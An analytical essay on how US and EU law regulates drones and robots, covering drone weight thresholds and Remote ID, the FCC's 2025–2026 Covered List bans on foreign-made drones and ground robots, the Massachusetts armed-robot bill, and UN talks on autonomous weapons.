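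Neither duty applies to a hobbyist's drone that weighs 0.55 pounds or less. Its owner still has to pass a safety test, keep the drone in sight and follow the restrictions around airports.

The exemption does not cover commercial flights. Commercial flyers must register every drone, whatever its weight, and registered drones must comply with Remote ID. An estate agent who photographs a house for work with a 249-gram drone has to register it, while a neighbour who photographs the house for pleasure with the same model does not.

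The drone would fall equally hard in both cases, so the injury calculation cannot explain the difference, but the amount of flying might. The FAA surveyed operators for its 2026 forecast compendium and found that licensed pilots who do paid or other non-recreational work averaged 206 such flights in 2025. Hobbyists who fly drones but not model aircraft averaged 26 total flights.

### The 249-gram drone

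In 2019 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, launched the Mavic Mini, a folding camera drone that weighs 249 grams and flies for about half an hour. DJI chose the weight to stay below regulatory thresholds. In Japan, where the main restrictions then began at 200 grams, it sold a 199-gram version with a smaller battery and a flight time of about 18 minutes. Japan lowered its threshold to 100 grams in 2022.

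Researchers have since found many such drones in American skies. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), a study by a university alliance that works for the FAA, used Remote ID receivers near airports to detect drones between November 2023 and November 2024. Of 2,187 drones sorted by weight, 32.4 percent weighed 0.55 pounds or less, and that share was rising. Only 2.5 percent weighed between 0.55 pounds and one pound. This gap is consistent with manufacturers designing drones to stay within the 0.55-pound limit, although a few popular models account for much of the sample. The true share of light drones is probably higher, because hobbyists who fly them don't have to broadcast Remote ID.

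According to the trade site DroneXL (2026), DJI's 249-gram Mini 4 Pro made up 19 percent of the drones detected in the follow-up study, more than any other model. The study's data run to November 2025.

National figures are rougher. The FAA estimates from import data that the fleet of drones under 250 grams peaked at 1.41 million in 2023 and fell to 885,000 in 2025. It cites retail reports suggesting that 60 to 70 percent are toys and starter models, many of which would presumably have been light anyway. Imports fell from 655,700 in 2023 to 310,000 in 2024 and 9,500 in 2025. The FAA points to hobbyists losing interest after the pandemic, but the 2025 drop looks more like the result of a broken supply chain, because Malaysia's share of these imports fell from 80 percent in 2023 to less than one percent in 2025. Most of the fall came before the US listing of foreign drones in December 2025.

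Whether the 249-gram drone evades the rule depends on the harm in question. Colt's Match Target rifle kept nearly everything that made the AR-15 dangerous, but DJI had to reduce the mass that causes injury to get its drone under the weight limit. By the task force's formula, a 249-gram drone lands with about a quarter of the energy of a 500-gram drone of the same size. The exemption therefore rewards a drone that is safer for people on the ground.

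A drone's weight matters much less for the other reasons to trace its owner. A light drone can film through a bedroom window or get in the way of a helicopter. ASSURE found that the Mini 3 Pro, another 249-gram model, was one of three models flown disproportionately often at 500 feet and above, where crewed aircraft are common. Collisions can also happen lower. In December 2023, a drone of unreported weight hit a sightseeing helicopter carrying three passengers about 200 feet up near Daytona Beach, Florida. The helicopter landed safely with about $60,000 of damage to its main blade.

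The 0.55-pound (249.5-gram) limit can also discourage owners from adding safety equipment. A 249-gram drone is only half a gram under the limit, so adding propeller guards puts it over. The larger battery that DJI sells for some Mini models does too.

### Rules that depend on the flight

Most commercial drone flights in the United States fall under Part 107, a set of FAA rules from 2016 for drones under 55 pounds. The pilot must hold a certificate, keep the drone in sight and, in most cases, fly it below 400 feet. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that flying a drone out of the pilot's sight requires an individual waiver, a serious limitation after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

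The requirement to keep a drone in sight is a proxy for avoiding other aircraft. It applies to a 249-gram drone as much as to a 20-kilogram one, so a manufacturer cannot get around it by making a drone a few grams lighter. To check compliance, an inspector needs to know where the drone and its pilot were during the flight, which he cannot learn by examining the drone. Remote ID is partly meant to provide this information. Most flyers seem to stay close. DroneXL reports from the follow-up study that 92.6 percent of flights remained within half a nautical mile of the operator.

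The 2021 amendment to Part 107 permits some flights over people. Drones in the lightest class qualify by weight, provided they have no exposed propellers that would cut skin. A heavier drone can qualify if its maker shows that its impact would injure a person no more than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds, about 15 joules. A drone that meets only a looser limit of 25 foot-pounds, about 34 joules, faces more restrictions on where it may fly. Both limits are far lower than the 80 joules behind the 250-gram line, but the figures are not directly comparable because a plastic drone bends on impact and passes on only part of its energy.

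In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS). It would replace case-by-case waivers with a standard approval process for deliveries, crop spraying, surveying and similar work. AirData lists a maximum weight of 1,320 pounds and says the rule is for organisations, while Part 107 is for individual pilots. Flights would have to stay at or below 400 feet and start from access-controlled sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

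As of early December 2026, Part 108 was still not final. The government had missed the 1 February deadline set by an executive order, as DroneXL (2026) noted in June. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House regulatory office had been reviewing the text since 10 July and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December.

The main dispute is over right of way. The proposal would sometimes require a crewed aircraft to give way to a drone if the crewed aircraft was not broadcasting its position electronically. Crewed aircraft would keep priority near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January. When nobody on the ground is watching the drone, its safety depends on equipment in both aircraft, and the FAA has to decide who must carry that equipment.

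### Europe's three categories

The EU's drone rules, which have applied since the end of 2020, sort flights by risk. In the open category nobody needs permission in advance, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay in the pilot's sight and fly no higher than 120 metres. Riskier flights fall into the specific category, where the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The certified category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those carrying passengers, and its rules resemble those for crewed aircraft.

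Within the open category, the permitted distance from people depends largely on the drone's weight. For new drones with an EU class label, the main limits are:

- Under 250 grams, the drone may pass over bystanders.
- Under 900 grams, the pilot must not plan to fly over bystanders. A heavier drone can also qualify if it would transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head.
- Under four kilograms, a pilot with extra training must keep 30 metres from bystanders, or five metres in a low-speed mode.
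- Other drones under 25 kilograms must stay away from bystanders and 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

No drone in the open category may fly over a crowd, which the EU defines as people packed so densely that they cannot move away. The EU also regulates privacy separately from weight. The operator of a 249-gram drone must register if the drone carries a camera or another sensor that can capture personal data, unless the drone is legally a toy.

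### The same drone over a field and a crowd

Suppose a pilot takes a 249-gram camera drone with unguarded propellers first to an empty field far from any airport, and then to a packed outdoor concert.

| | Over the field | Over the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| US, for fun | Safety test, but no registration or Remote ID | Hobby safety guidelines, which the law makes binding, generally rule it out |
| US, for pay | Pilot certificate, registration and Remote ID | Not allowed without a waiver, because of the propellers |
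| EU, for fun or pay | Operator registers because of the camera | Needs an authorisation in the specific category |

If the commercial American pilot added propeller guards, her drone would be too heavy for the lightest class. She would need a waiver or a heavier model whose maker had shown that it met an injury limit. A lighter drone with built-in guards might qualify, and DJI has sold one that weighs 135 grams since 2024. Neither change would let the European pilot fly over the crowd, because the open category bans this at every weight.

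If the pilot brings a two-kilogram drone to the field instead, the American requirements change only for the hobbyist, who now has to register the drone and have it broadcast its identity and location. The European pilot would now have to keep a minimum distance from any walkers who appeared.

### Remote ID in practice

In April 2025, according to ASSURE, owners had reported Remote ID equipment on half of commercial FAA registrations and 31 percent of recreational ones. These figures do not measure compliance, because some registered drones are not flown and others fly only at exempt sites. The receivers cannot measure it either, because they miss any drone that does not broadcast.

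The receivers do show how broadcasting drones are flown. The FAA publishes maps of the airspace near airports, with an altitude limit for each square. DroneXL reports that in the follow-up study, 58 percent of flights in the mapped squares went above the limit. Some of those pilots may have had separate permission, which the broadcasts do not show.

Police were slow to use the system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed it three months after full enforcement began. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the state, local and tribal forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how it could help an investigation. A broadcast identifies the drone but not its owner, so an officer also needs the FAA's registration records. The FAA planned to provide access to those records through an electronic link but had no timetable for doing so.

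The FAA had built that link by January 2026. In March, it showed police at a national conference how to use an app that displays the records. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish its own app for police by the end of August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation for a plan and timeline as open.

Officers also have little time to act. ASSURE puts the range of a broadcast at about ten miles or less, and most flights last under 35 minutes. There is no consolidated national network of receivers, so an officer generally needs a receiver nearby while the drone is in the air. Even then, the receiver may not pick up a hobbyist's 249-gram drone, which is not required to broadcast.

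## The US import ban on foreign-made drones and ground robots

The FAA regulates how people fly drones, but a new drone model can't go on sale without approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Since December 2025 the FCC has refused to approve new foreign-made drones, with some exceptions. In July 2026 it extended this policy to most foreign-made ground robots. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the July decision the most consequential measure yet directed at the hardware layer of AI.

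### How the Covered List works

Most electronic devices need an equipment authorization from the FCC before a company can import, market or sell them in the United States. The Covered List names equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety, and the FCC cannot give listed equipment a new authorization. Applicants must certify that their product is not on the list.

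According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the agency can add equipment to the list only when national security authorities direct it to, and it must then do so. For the drone and robot listings, the White House convened a group of agencies, which sent the FCC a written determination.

A listing applies only to new models. If the FCC authorized a model earlier, companies can still import and sell it, and owners can still use it. The robot listing also doesn't affect sales to federal agencies.

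The first entries, in March 2021, named companies such as Huawei and ZTE. The drone entry was the first to target a whole category of foreign-made products, regardless of which company made them.

### The drone listing and its corrections

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the agency's Covered List on 22 December 2025. The determination behind it warned of surveillance, data theft and attacks, including at World Cup and Olympic venues, and noted that a software update could disable a foreign drone. It also argued that the country needs its own drone industry in case of war. The components included batteries, motors, flight controllers and navigation systems, so the listing also affected American manufacturers that relied on imported motors. The entry had no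 weight limit, so it covered a new 249-gram foreign drone, light enough to escape hobby registration, as well as a 20-kilogram one.

The FCC began to narrow the listing 16 days later, on 7 January 2026. It exempted drones and parts on the Blue UAS Cleared List, a Pentagon list of vetted products, and those that count as domestic under the federal Buy American standard. Both exemptions were to expire on 1 January 2027, according to JD Supra's *FCC Exempts Certain Drones from Covered List* (2026), but the FCC has since extended them by a year. It later exempted toy drones, including those with foreign parts. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) calls the original prohibition overbroad.

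Other manufacturers can ask for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a particular product or class of products. The FCC granted the first four for drone products in March, according to AVweb's *FCC Exempts Four Drones From Import Ban* (2026), and they run until at least the end of 2026.

The listing was meant to protect Americans from hackers, but it could also have left known security flaws unfixed. Rules the FCC adopted in October 2025 barred manufacturers from making even minor changes to covered equipment, and software updates counted as changes. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* explains that this could have blocked basic security patches for drones people already owned. The FCC waived the restriction, at first narrowly, and in May 2026 extended the waiver to 2029.

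### The effect on DJI

DJI can still sell models that the FCC authorized before the listing, but it needs an exemption to launch new ones in the United States. However, the FCC has revoked some of the old authorizations without announcing it, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*.

Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70 percent year on year after the listing, according to *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* in Tom's Hardware. The listing probably explains only part of the drop, because imports of the lightest drones had already collapsed during 2025, before the FCC acted.

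DJI sued over the listing in the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on 20 February 2026. In a statement quoted by Commercial UAV News (2026), the company said the decision was "procedurally and substantively flawed" and denied American customers its latest technology. The FCC asked the court to dismiss the case as premature, because one of its bureaus had issued the listing and a company must normally ask the full Commission to review a bureau's decision before going to court. The Commission has no particular deadline for such a review, while the ban applies from the first day. In its April filing, DJI (2026) argued that the listing was already a final order that a court could review.

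DJI's second lawsuit concerns the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in that case on 14 August, but the ruling does not remove the FCC's restrictions (DroneLife, 2026).

A ban on DJI by name would have been easier to get around. In 2024, Anzu Robotics, a Texas company, launched a drone built in Malaysia with technology licensed from DJI. A new Malaysian-built model needs an exemption whatever its brand, because the FCC's category depends on where a drone is made. DJI and Anzu models authorized before the listing can stay on the market.

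### What counts as an advanced robotic device

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* sets out the definition. It covers a mechanical mobile device, such as a humanoid or a four-legged robot, that meets all of these conditions:

- **Movement.** It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground. Legs, wheels and tracks all count.
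- **Distance.** It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, in response to commands, sensor data or both. A machine that a person steers remotely can therefore qualify, although Calo would not call it a robot.
- **Weight.** It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), including its docking station if it has one.
- **Sensor.** It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
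- **Connection.** It has a component capable of a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, by cable or radio.
- **Software.** It has software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and it includes the weights of an AI model, which are its learned parameters.

The reference to AI weights makes little practical difference, because ordinary firmware also meets the software condition. The condition doesn't require anyone to test what the model can do, so a vacuum cleaner with a simple navigation program and a humanoid running a frontier model both meet it.

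The definition excludes connected road vehicles of any weight, vehicles that run only on rails, drones (which have their own entry), underwater vehicles, medical devices, and fixed robots intended for industrial or medical use.

Suppose a foreign manufacturer wants to introduce four new machines:

| Machine | Moves on the ground? | Over 4.4 lb with dock? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with cameras and Wi-Fi | Yes | Yes | Covered |
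| Robot vacuum with a camera, Wi-Fi and a heavy dock | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| Networked arm bolted to a factory floor | No | Yes | Not covered |
| Four-pound robot with a camera and Wi-Fi, but no dock | Yes | No | Not covered |

The definition describes a robot's body and covers any way of moving on the ground, so replacing the humanoid's legs with wheels would not take it out of the category. Changing its purpose might, because the medical exclusion depends on what a robot is for. That exclusion includes mobility aids, so if regulators classed the care-home robot as a device for helping patients out of chairs, it would leave the category with its cameras and microphones unchanged.

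The vacuum's manufacturer could get around the ban by leaving out the network connection. Customers would lose the phone app, but the vacuum would be less dangerous because hackers would have no way in. Slowing the connection to just under the limit would reduce the danger much less. At 100 kilobits per second, a robot could still send a one-megabyte floor plan of a house in 80 seconds, and a command to move its arm takes far less data.

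The factory arm would be covered if its manufacturer mounted it on a moving base. Morrison Foerster warns of borderline cases, such as nominally fixed robots that a factory can reposition. The four-pound robot would be covered if it came with a half-pound charging dock, although the dock would not help it see, hear or transmit anything.

### What counts as foreign-produced

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under the Buy American standard. The manufacturer must make it in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65 percent of its component costs. That threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. Sidley notes that no earlier entry on the Covered List took its definition from a trade-law standard.

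A hypothetical robot is assembled in Ohio from $10,000 of parts, of which $4,000 are imported: $3,750 for motors, $200 for Chinese cameras and $50 for a Chinese radio module. Only 60 percent of the component cost is domestic, so the robot counts as foreign-produced. If the company switches to American motors at the same price and keeps the Chinese cameras and radio, the domestic share rises to 97.5 percent. The robot is then outside the ban, although the data that officials worry about still passes through the Chinese parts.

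Law firms differ on whether commercially available off-the-shelf products can qualify without passing the component test. Morrison Foerster says they can, which could let in household robots assembled in America mostly from foreign parts. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that FCC guidance allows a device only if it passes the component test.

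Whether a robot counts as foreign-produced does not depend on where it was designed or where its software was written. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. A Chinese-owned factory in the United States could therefore make robots that fall outside the ban, while an American company that builds its robots in Mexico would need an exemption.

### Data theft, remote takeover and foreign supply

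The public notice from the FCC (2026) gives the government's reasons. Hostile actors could use the data that robots collect to spy on Americans, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". Reliance on foreign robots could also disrupt the American economy and national security.

Officials had evidence for the first two concerns. K&L Gates lists three incidents that the determination cites:

- In early 2026 someone discovered a vulnerability that gave remote access to thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, including their live cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes.
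- In September 2025 an exploit that reportedly affected robots from the Chinese company Unitree let an attacker take one over and scan for others nearby. The determination raised the prospect of a "humanoid botnet", in which infected robots attack one another in turn.
- In April 2025 a report identified a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign four-legged robots, which gave remote access to the camera and full control.

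These incidents show that connected robots can be dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that rules should depend on where a robot is made. The first two involved security flaws, which careless programmers in any country can introduce. The third is better evidence for the ban, because a hidden backdoor may be deliberate and a government could pressure a manufacturer within its reach to install one.

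The conditions in the definition also serve different purposes. The sensor and the network connection matter for spying, but weight hardly does, for robots or drones. For remote takeover, weight is a reasonable guide to how much damage a robot could do. Dependence on foreign supply has little to do with cameras or Wi-Fi, since an unconnected warehouse robot could be just as hard to replace in a trade war. A robot must meet every condition to be covered, so a condition that suits one harm can exclude robots that pose another.

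The gap is widest for foreign supply. Factories depend heavily on fixed arms, which the definition excludes even when they are networked. The robot entry also excludes motors and batteries sold separately, although the drone entry covers critical components. Foreign parts count only as a share of a finished robot's cost.

The exemption for old models leaves a more immediate gap. Unitree's G1 humanoid can still be sold in the United States, according to *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the measure. Roborock, one of the large Chinese vacuum makers, launched a new model in the United States after showing it at a Berlin trade fair in September, presumably under an authorization granted before 28 July. A company that redesigned its robot to remove a known flaw would need an exemption to sell the new version but could keep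 selling the old one.

The government learned from its mistake with drone updates and allowed security patches for authorized robots from the first day, until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver does not cover hardware, so a flaw in a chip may be harder to fix. Cooley (2026) suggests that manufacturers may be able to get permission for some hardware changes, as router makers have, if the changes do not improve the product.

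### The case for an origin rule

The best argument for considering a robot's origin is that a security test can check only the software installed on the day of the test, and whoever controls the updates can change that software afterward. A government that does not trust the company behind a robot may therefore have good reason to refuse it even if inspectors find nothing wrong.

But this argument is about who controls the robot, and place of production is only a rough proxy for that. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars uses a closer proxy, a link to China or Russia. It covers software from model year 2027 and connectivity hardware from model year 2030. The robot listing took effect immediately and covers every foreign country. Techlicious' *The US Just Banned Your Next Robot Vacuum and Lawn Mower* points out that it includes the home robots that Samsung and LG have been demonstrating,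 although both companies are from South Korea, an American ally.

A ban on all foreign countries is easier to enforce than a ban on China alone. Under a China-only ban, a Chinese company could move final assembly to Vietnam or license its design to a partner elsewhere, and officials would have to trace owners and contracts across several countries. Under the present rule, they need to check only where the factory is and what the parts cost, although working out the cost of parts may still be laborious for a company with complicated supply chains.

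The Foundation for American Innovation defends the listing as both a security measure and industrial policy. It argues that the United States has acted before foreign robots become as embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment became in communications networks, and that American manufacturers can now compete in a protected market. The argument about timing is strongest for humanoids, which few people own yet, but the listing came late for robot vacuums. Techlicious reports that the five biggest robot vacuum makers are all Chinese, and that Roomba's manufacturer, iRobot, went bankrupt and now belongs to its former Chinese contractor.

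FCC guidance confirms that the listing covers vacuums and lawn mowers if they meet the definition, and Sidley notes that the case for the listing rested partly on flaws in household robots. Tom's Hardware's suggestion that the FCC might have included vacuums by accident now seems wrong.

Industry critics accept that there are security risks but object to the rule's breadth. Consumer Reports quotes a call for policies that are "targeted, transparent, and focused on genuine security risks". A vacuum that maps a home does pose such a risk. The objection is stronger for a delivery robot from a trusted company in an allied country, because it needs the same exemption as a robot with a suspected backdoor.

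### Guidance and exemptions since July

On 3 August, K&L Gates gave an automated guided vehicle, which carries goods around a warehouse, as an example of a product that might fall outside the listing. The FCC updated its guidance on 20 August without changing the robot definition. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that these vehicles may be covered even if they only follow fixed paths. Specialists could not be sure from the text whether the vehicles were covered, so a warehouse manager probably couldn't be either.

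The same day, the FCC rewrote its entry for foreign power inverters, which it had listed alongside robots in July. Inverters convert electricity from sources such as solar panels. The new wording excludes those that cannot connect to the public grid, because the Pentagon thinks they generally pose no risk to the grid. As with drones, the government had listed a whole category first and decided within weeks which products worried it.

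Robot manufacturers can seek a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, but must apply by 1 January 2028. They must disclose their owners, every component and its country of origin, and who controls software updates. The disclosure about software updates addresses the risk of remote takeover more directly than anything in the definition of a foreign-produced robot.

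Applicants must also submit a plan for making robots in the United States, with figures for investment, hiring and factory space, and report on their progress every quarter. These plans may eventually reduce dependence on foreign supply, but they don't make the imported robots more secure in the meantime. A company that doesn't want to build an American factory could find approval difficult even if its robot is secure against spying.

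The first approvals for ground robots came on 9 September, for four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) stresses that the decision applies only to those products and gives the Chinese vacuum makers no assurance.

The FCC has proposed further restrictions. One would let a company import only 40 foreign robots for research and development without authorization, down from 4,000, according to K&L Gates. Pillsbury describes a separate proposal to stop imports of "military-grade" drones that the FCC has already approved. If adopted, it would weaken the protection for older models, which has so far limited the ban's effect.

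### Bills on federal purchases

The robot listing does not affect federal purchases, even though a hijacked robot could do more harm at an army base or a power station than in most homes. Two bills in Congress, the American Security Robotics Act and the Humanoid ROBOT Act, would restrict federal purchases of Chinese robots.

A government purchasing rule is narrower than an import ban. Households can still buy what they like, and the government can enforce the rule through its own contracts. The rule can also single out China without requiring customs officers to check who owns the manufacturer of each imported device.

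A robot's shape is a poor basis for such a rule. If Congress restricted only humanoids, an agency could still buy a Chinese four-legged robot with the same cameras and radio. The suspected backdoor reported in April 2025 was in four-legged robots. The FCC's definition avoids this problem by covering both humanoids and four-legged robots. Unless Congress passes the two bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

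## Laws on what robots may do: weapons, companionship and classrooms

The US import ban depends on where a manufacturer builds a robot, not on how the owner uses it. Other rules combine a type of machine with a type of conduct, such as mounting a gun on a robot, or letting a humanoid encourage emotional dependence or teach a class. Comparing the same conduct with and without the machine shows which half of such a rule matters more. If the conduct would be just as harmful without the machine, or is already a crime, specifying the machine adds little to the rule.

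### The Massachusetts bill on armed robots

In May 2026 the Massachusetts House of Representatives voted 155 to 1 to ban armed robots. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) defines a robotic device as one that can move or fly and operates at a distance from its operator, in response to commands, sensor data or both. The wording resembles the FCC's definition for the import ban, but it does not require a minimum weight, a sensor or a network connection. A radio-controlled toy car would qualify, and it seems a driverless taxi would too.

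The bill defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure a person, including guns, explosives, chemical irritants and weaponised lasers. It would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot that carries one. A first offence would bring 18 months to five years in prison, and a fourth would bring 10 to 15 years.

This ban depends almost entirely on whether the robot carries a weapon. Its definition of a robot is so wide that a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by swapping legs for wheels or making the machine lighter. The owner of an armed robot would have to remove the gun to comply, whereas gunmakers could satisfy the 1994 feature test by removing a bayonet mount.

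Some cases are still doubtful. A sentry gun bolted to a roof can swivel but cannot travel, and the bill does not make clear whether swivelling counts as movement. Humanoids raise a harder problem, because a robot with hands can hold a weapon without having one mounted on it. A court would probably call a robot holding a rifle "equipped" with a weapon, but the ban may not apply to one holding a kitchen knife, because the knife's maker designed it to cut food.

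John Gaskey, the only member to vote against the bill, told the Daily Hampshire Gazette that it would stop farmers from spraying their fields by drone, since the banned weapons include chemical agents. This looks like a misreading, because a crop sprayer is not designed to injure people and a court would probably read the list of examples in light of the general definition before it. A better example of overbreadth is a warehouse drone with pepper spray, which would be illegal even where a human guard could lawfully carry the same spray.

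### What the ban adds to existing law

Supporters of the bill pointed to two planned attacks in other states. According to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026), the authorities caught a Tennessee man in November 2024 as he prepared to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and a court sent an Arizona teenager to prison for planning to detonate one at a Phoenix pride parade. Both cases show that the danger is real, but also that prosecutors can already deal with it, because bombs and attempted attacks are illegal whatever carries the explosive.

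Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA has authorised it, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. So the Massachusetts ban would add most for ground-based machines fitted with weapons that are legal to own. At a hearing in July 2025, Kelly Peterson, a lawyer at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, gave examples, describing videos of people mounting machine guns on robot dogs and selling robots with flamethrowers (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*).

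There is a reasonable case for treating armed robots differently from handheld guns. Someone who fires a rifle has to be present and risks arrest or return fire, whereas a robot's operator can shoot from another building, and police may not know whom to look for. A hacker who took over the robot would also control the gun. Punishing possession would let the state step in before anyone is hurt, which assault law mostly does not allow.

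The case for a separate clause is weaker. It would criminalise using any robot, armed or not, to threaten to commit a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them, with up to two and a half years in jail for a first offence. Massachusetts already punishes criminal harassment with the same maximum jail term, under the section of law that the clause cites. The state also punishes threats to commit a crime with up to six months in jail. Someone who made such a threat by robot would therefore face a maximum jail term five times as long as someone who made it by telephone, though the victim may be no more frightened.

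The ban on restraint may be the part of the clause that changes most, and it could prohibit harmless or even helpful conduct. The bill has no medical exemption, so a care home may be committing an offence if it programs its robot to hold a confused resident by the arm when she tries to walk into the road. A legislature might well want a rule about robots that hold old people against their will, but it would presumably want to write one for care homes, with doctors and relatives in mind, rather than rely on a bill about weapons.

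### Support from robot makers

Boston Dynamics testified in favour of the bill along with MassRobotics, a Boston robotics organisation, and the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade group. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including China's Unitree, had pledged not to arm their robots.

Industry backing for a criminal law is unusual, but this bill would place little burden on these companies. Boston Dynamics' conditions of sale already forbid customers to arm its robots, and defence contractors would keep their exemption for work under federal contracts. The companies would also benefit from having the state police customers who break the rules, since a viral video of an armed robot dog is bad publicity for everyone who sells robot dogs. This doesn't make the bill a bad one, but it does make the companies' support weak evidence about how well the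 bill would work.

### Exemptions for soldiers and police

The bill does not apply to the US military or the Massachusetts National Guard. The attorney general could also grant waivers for testing defences against armed robots, for education and for entertainment.

The Massachusetts bill would give police less latitude than some accounts suggest. It would let them use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and to train for these tasks. (The training clause cites itself, presumably by mistake.) In 2016, police in Dallas killed a suspected gunman with explosives strapped to a robot. The bill does not appear to permit this, since its list of police uses includes destroying property but not attacking people.

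The warrant rule covers only robots that carry a weapon or "disrupter technology", and only where an officer would need a warrant anyway. It would not cover an unarmed police drone filming a back garden, although Athol Daily News describes it as a limit on police drones in general. Police would also have to report every quarter on each use of an armed robot. This may be the more useful safeguard, because residents can seldom find out at present how often police use armed robots.

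Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill, AB 2681, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, an overview by the law firm Mintz, Newsom objected that the bill would rule out beneficial police uses and limit the ability of police to use robotic force in some circumstances. He did not dispute the definition of a robot or whether civilians should be allowed to arm one.

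Guariglia (2026) sees danger in the police use that Newsom wanted to protect. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, Guariglia writes that people across the United States are finding that no law protects them from armed police robots. A wider police exemption might have saved the California bill, but the bill would then not have covered the armed robots that residents are perhaps most likely to meet. Oakland officials have discussed attaching a shotgun to a four-wheeled police robot.

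Other states have proposed different limits. New York's bill, S3133, resembles the one in Massachusetts but relies on penalties of $25,000 to $100,000, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. The bill covers both remote-controlled and autonomous machines and exempts defence companies and some police work. A Montana proposal would have barred everyone, including police, from arming a robot. A Rhode Island bill would have stopped police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, armed or unarmed. Of these proposals, only Rhode Island's targets the machine itself. That would address fears of surveillance or intimidation, which do not depend on the robot being armed, but it would also deprive police of robots that check suspicious packages.

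### The Massachusetts bill in late 2026

After the House vote, the stand-alone bill went to the Senate's budget committee, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) showed no further movement by September. The Senate instead included the armed-robot ban as an amendment to a large economic development bill, which it passed on 23 July, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The House had passed its own version of the development bill, so the two chambers had to agree on a common text.

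Legislators have until 5 January 2027, when the term ends and unfinished bills expire. In mid-November 13 bills were outstanding, and the House majority leader did not expect to complete them all (Lisinski, *Lower your expectations*, 2026). Neither chamber held a roll call in the last full week of November (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27*, 2026). In 2024 the Senate put a similar ban into an economic development bill, but negotiators took it out of the final deal, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026), a local news report written with AI assistance.

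### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Their working text describes such a weapon as a combination of arms and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. This definition does not depend on the machine's weight or on whether it has legs, wheels or wings.

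As a result, the Geneva definition and the Massachusetts ban cover quite different machines:

| Machine | Massachusetts bill | UN working definition |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian's robot dog with a rifle, aimed and fired by remote control | Banned | Not covered |
| Civilian's robot dog that picks its own targets and shoots | Banned | Covered |
| Army drone that picks its own targets and strikes | Exempt | Covered |
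| Army drone whose pilot chooses every target | Exempt | Not covered |

The two approaches differ because they address different harms. Massachusetts legislators are worried about private violence, where it hardly matters whether a person or a program pulls the trigger. The Geneva talks are about who decides to kill in war. Armies already have armed vehicles and aircraft of many shapes, so a definition based on the platform would either cover most of their equipment or fail to address who makes that decision. Autonomous weapons are one of the two uses of AI for which Bennett Moses and her colleagues thought a technology-specific rule was justified.

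A definition based on function can cover weapons that few governments want to give up. Some warships, for example, have for decades carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Many governments have therefore favoured banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. Compliance is also hard to check, because an inspector can see a rifle on a robot's back but not whether the software waits for a human decision.

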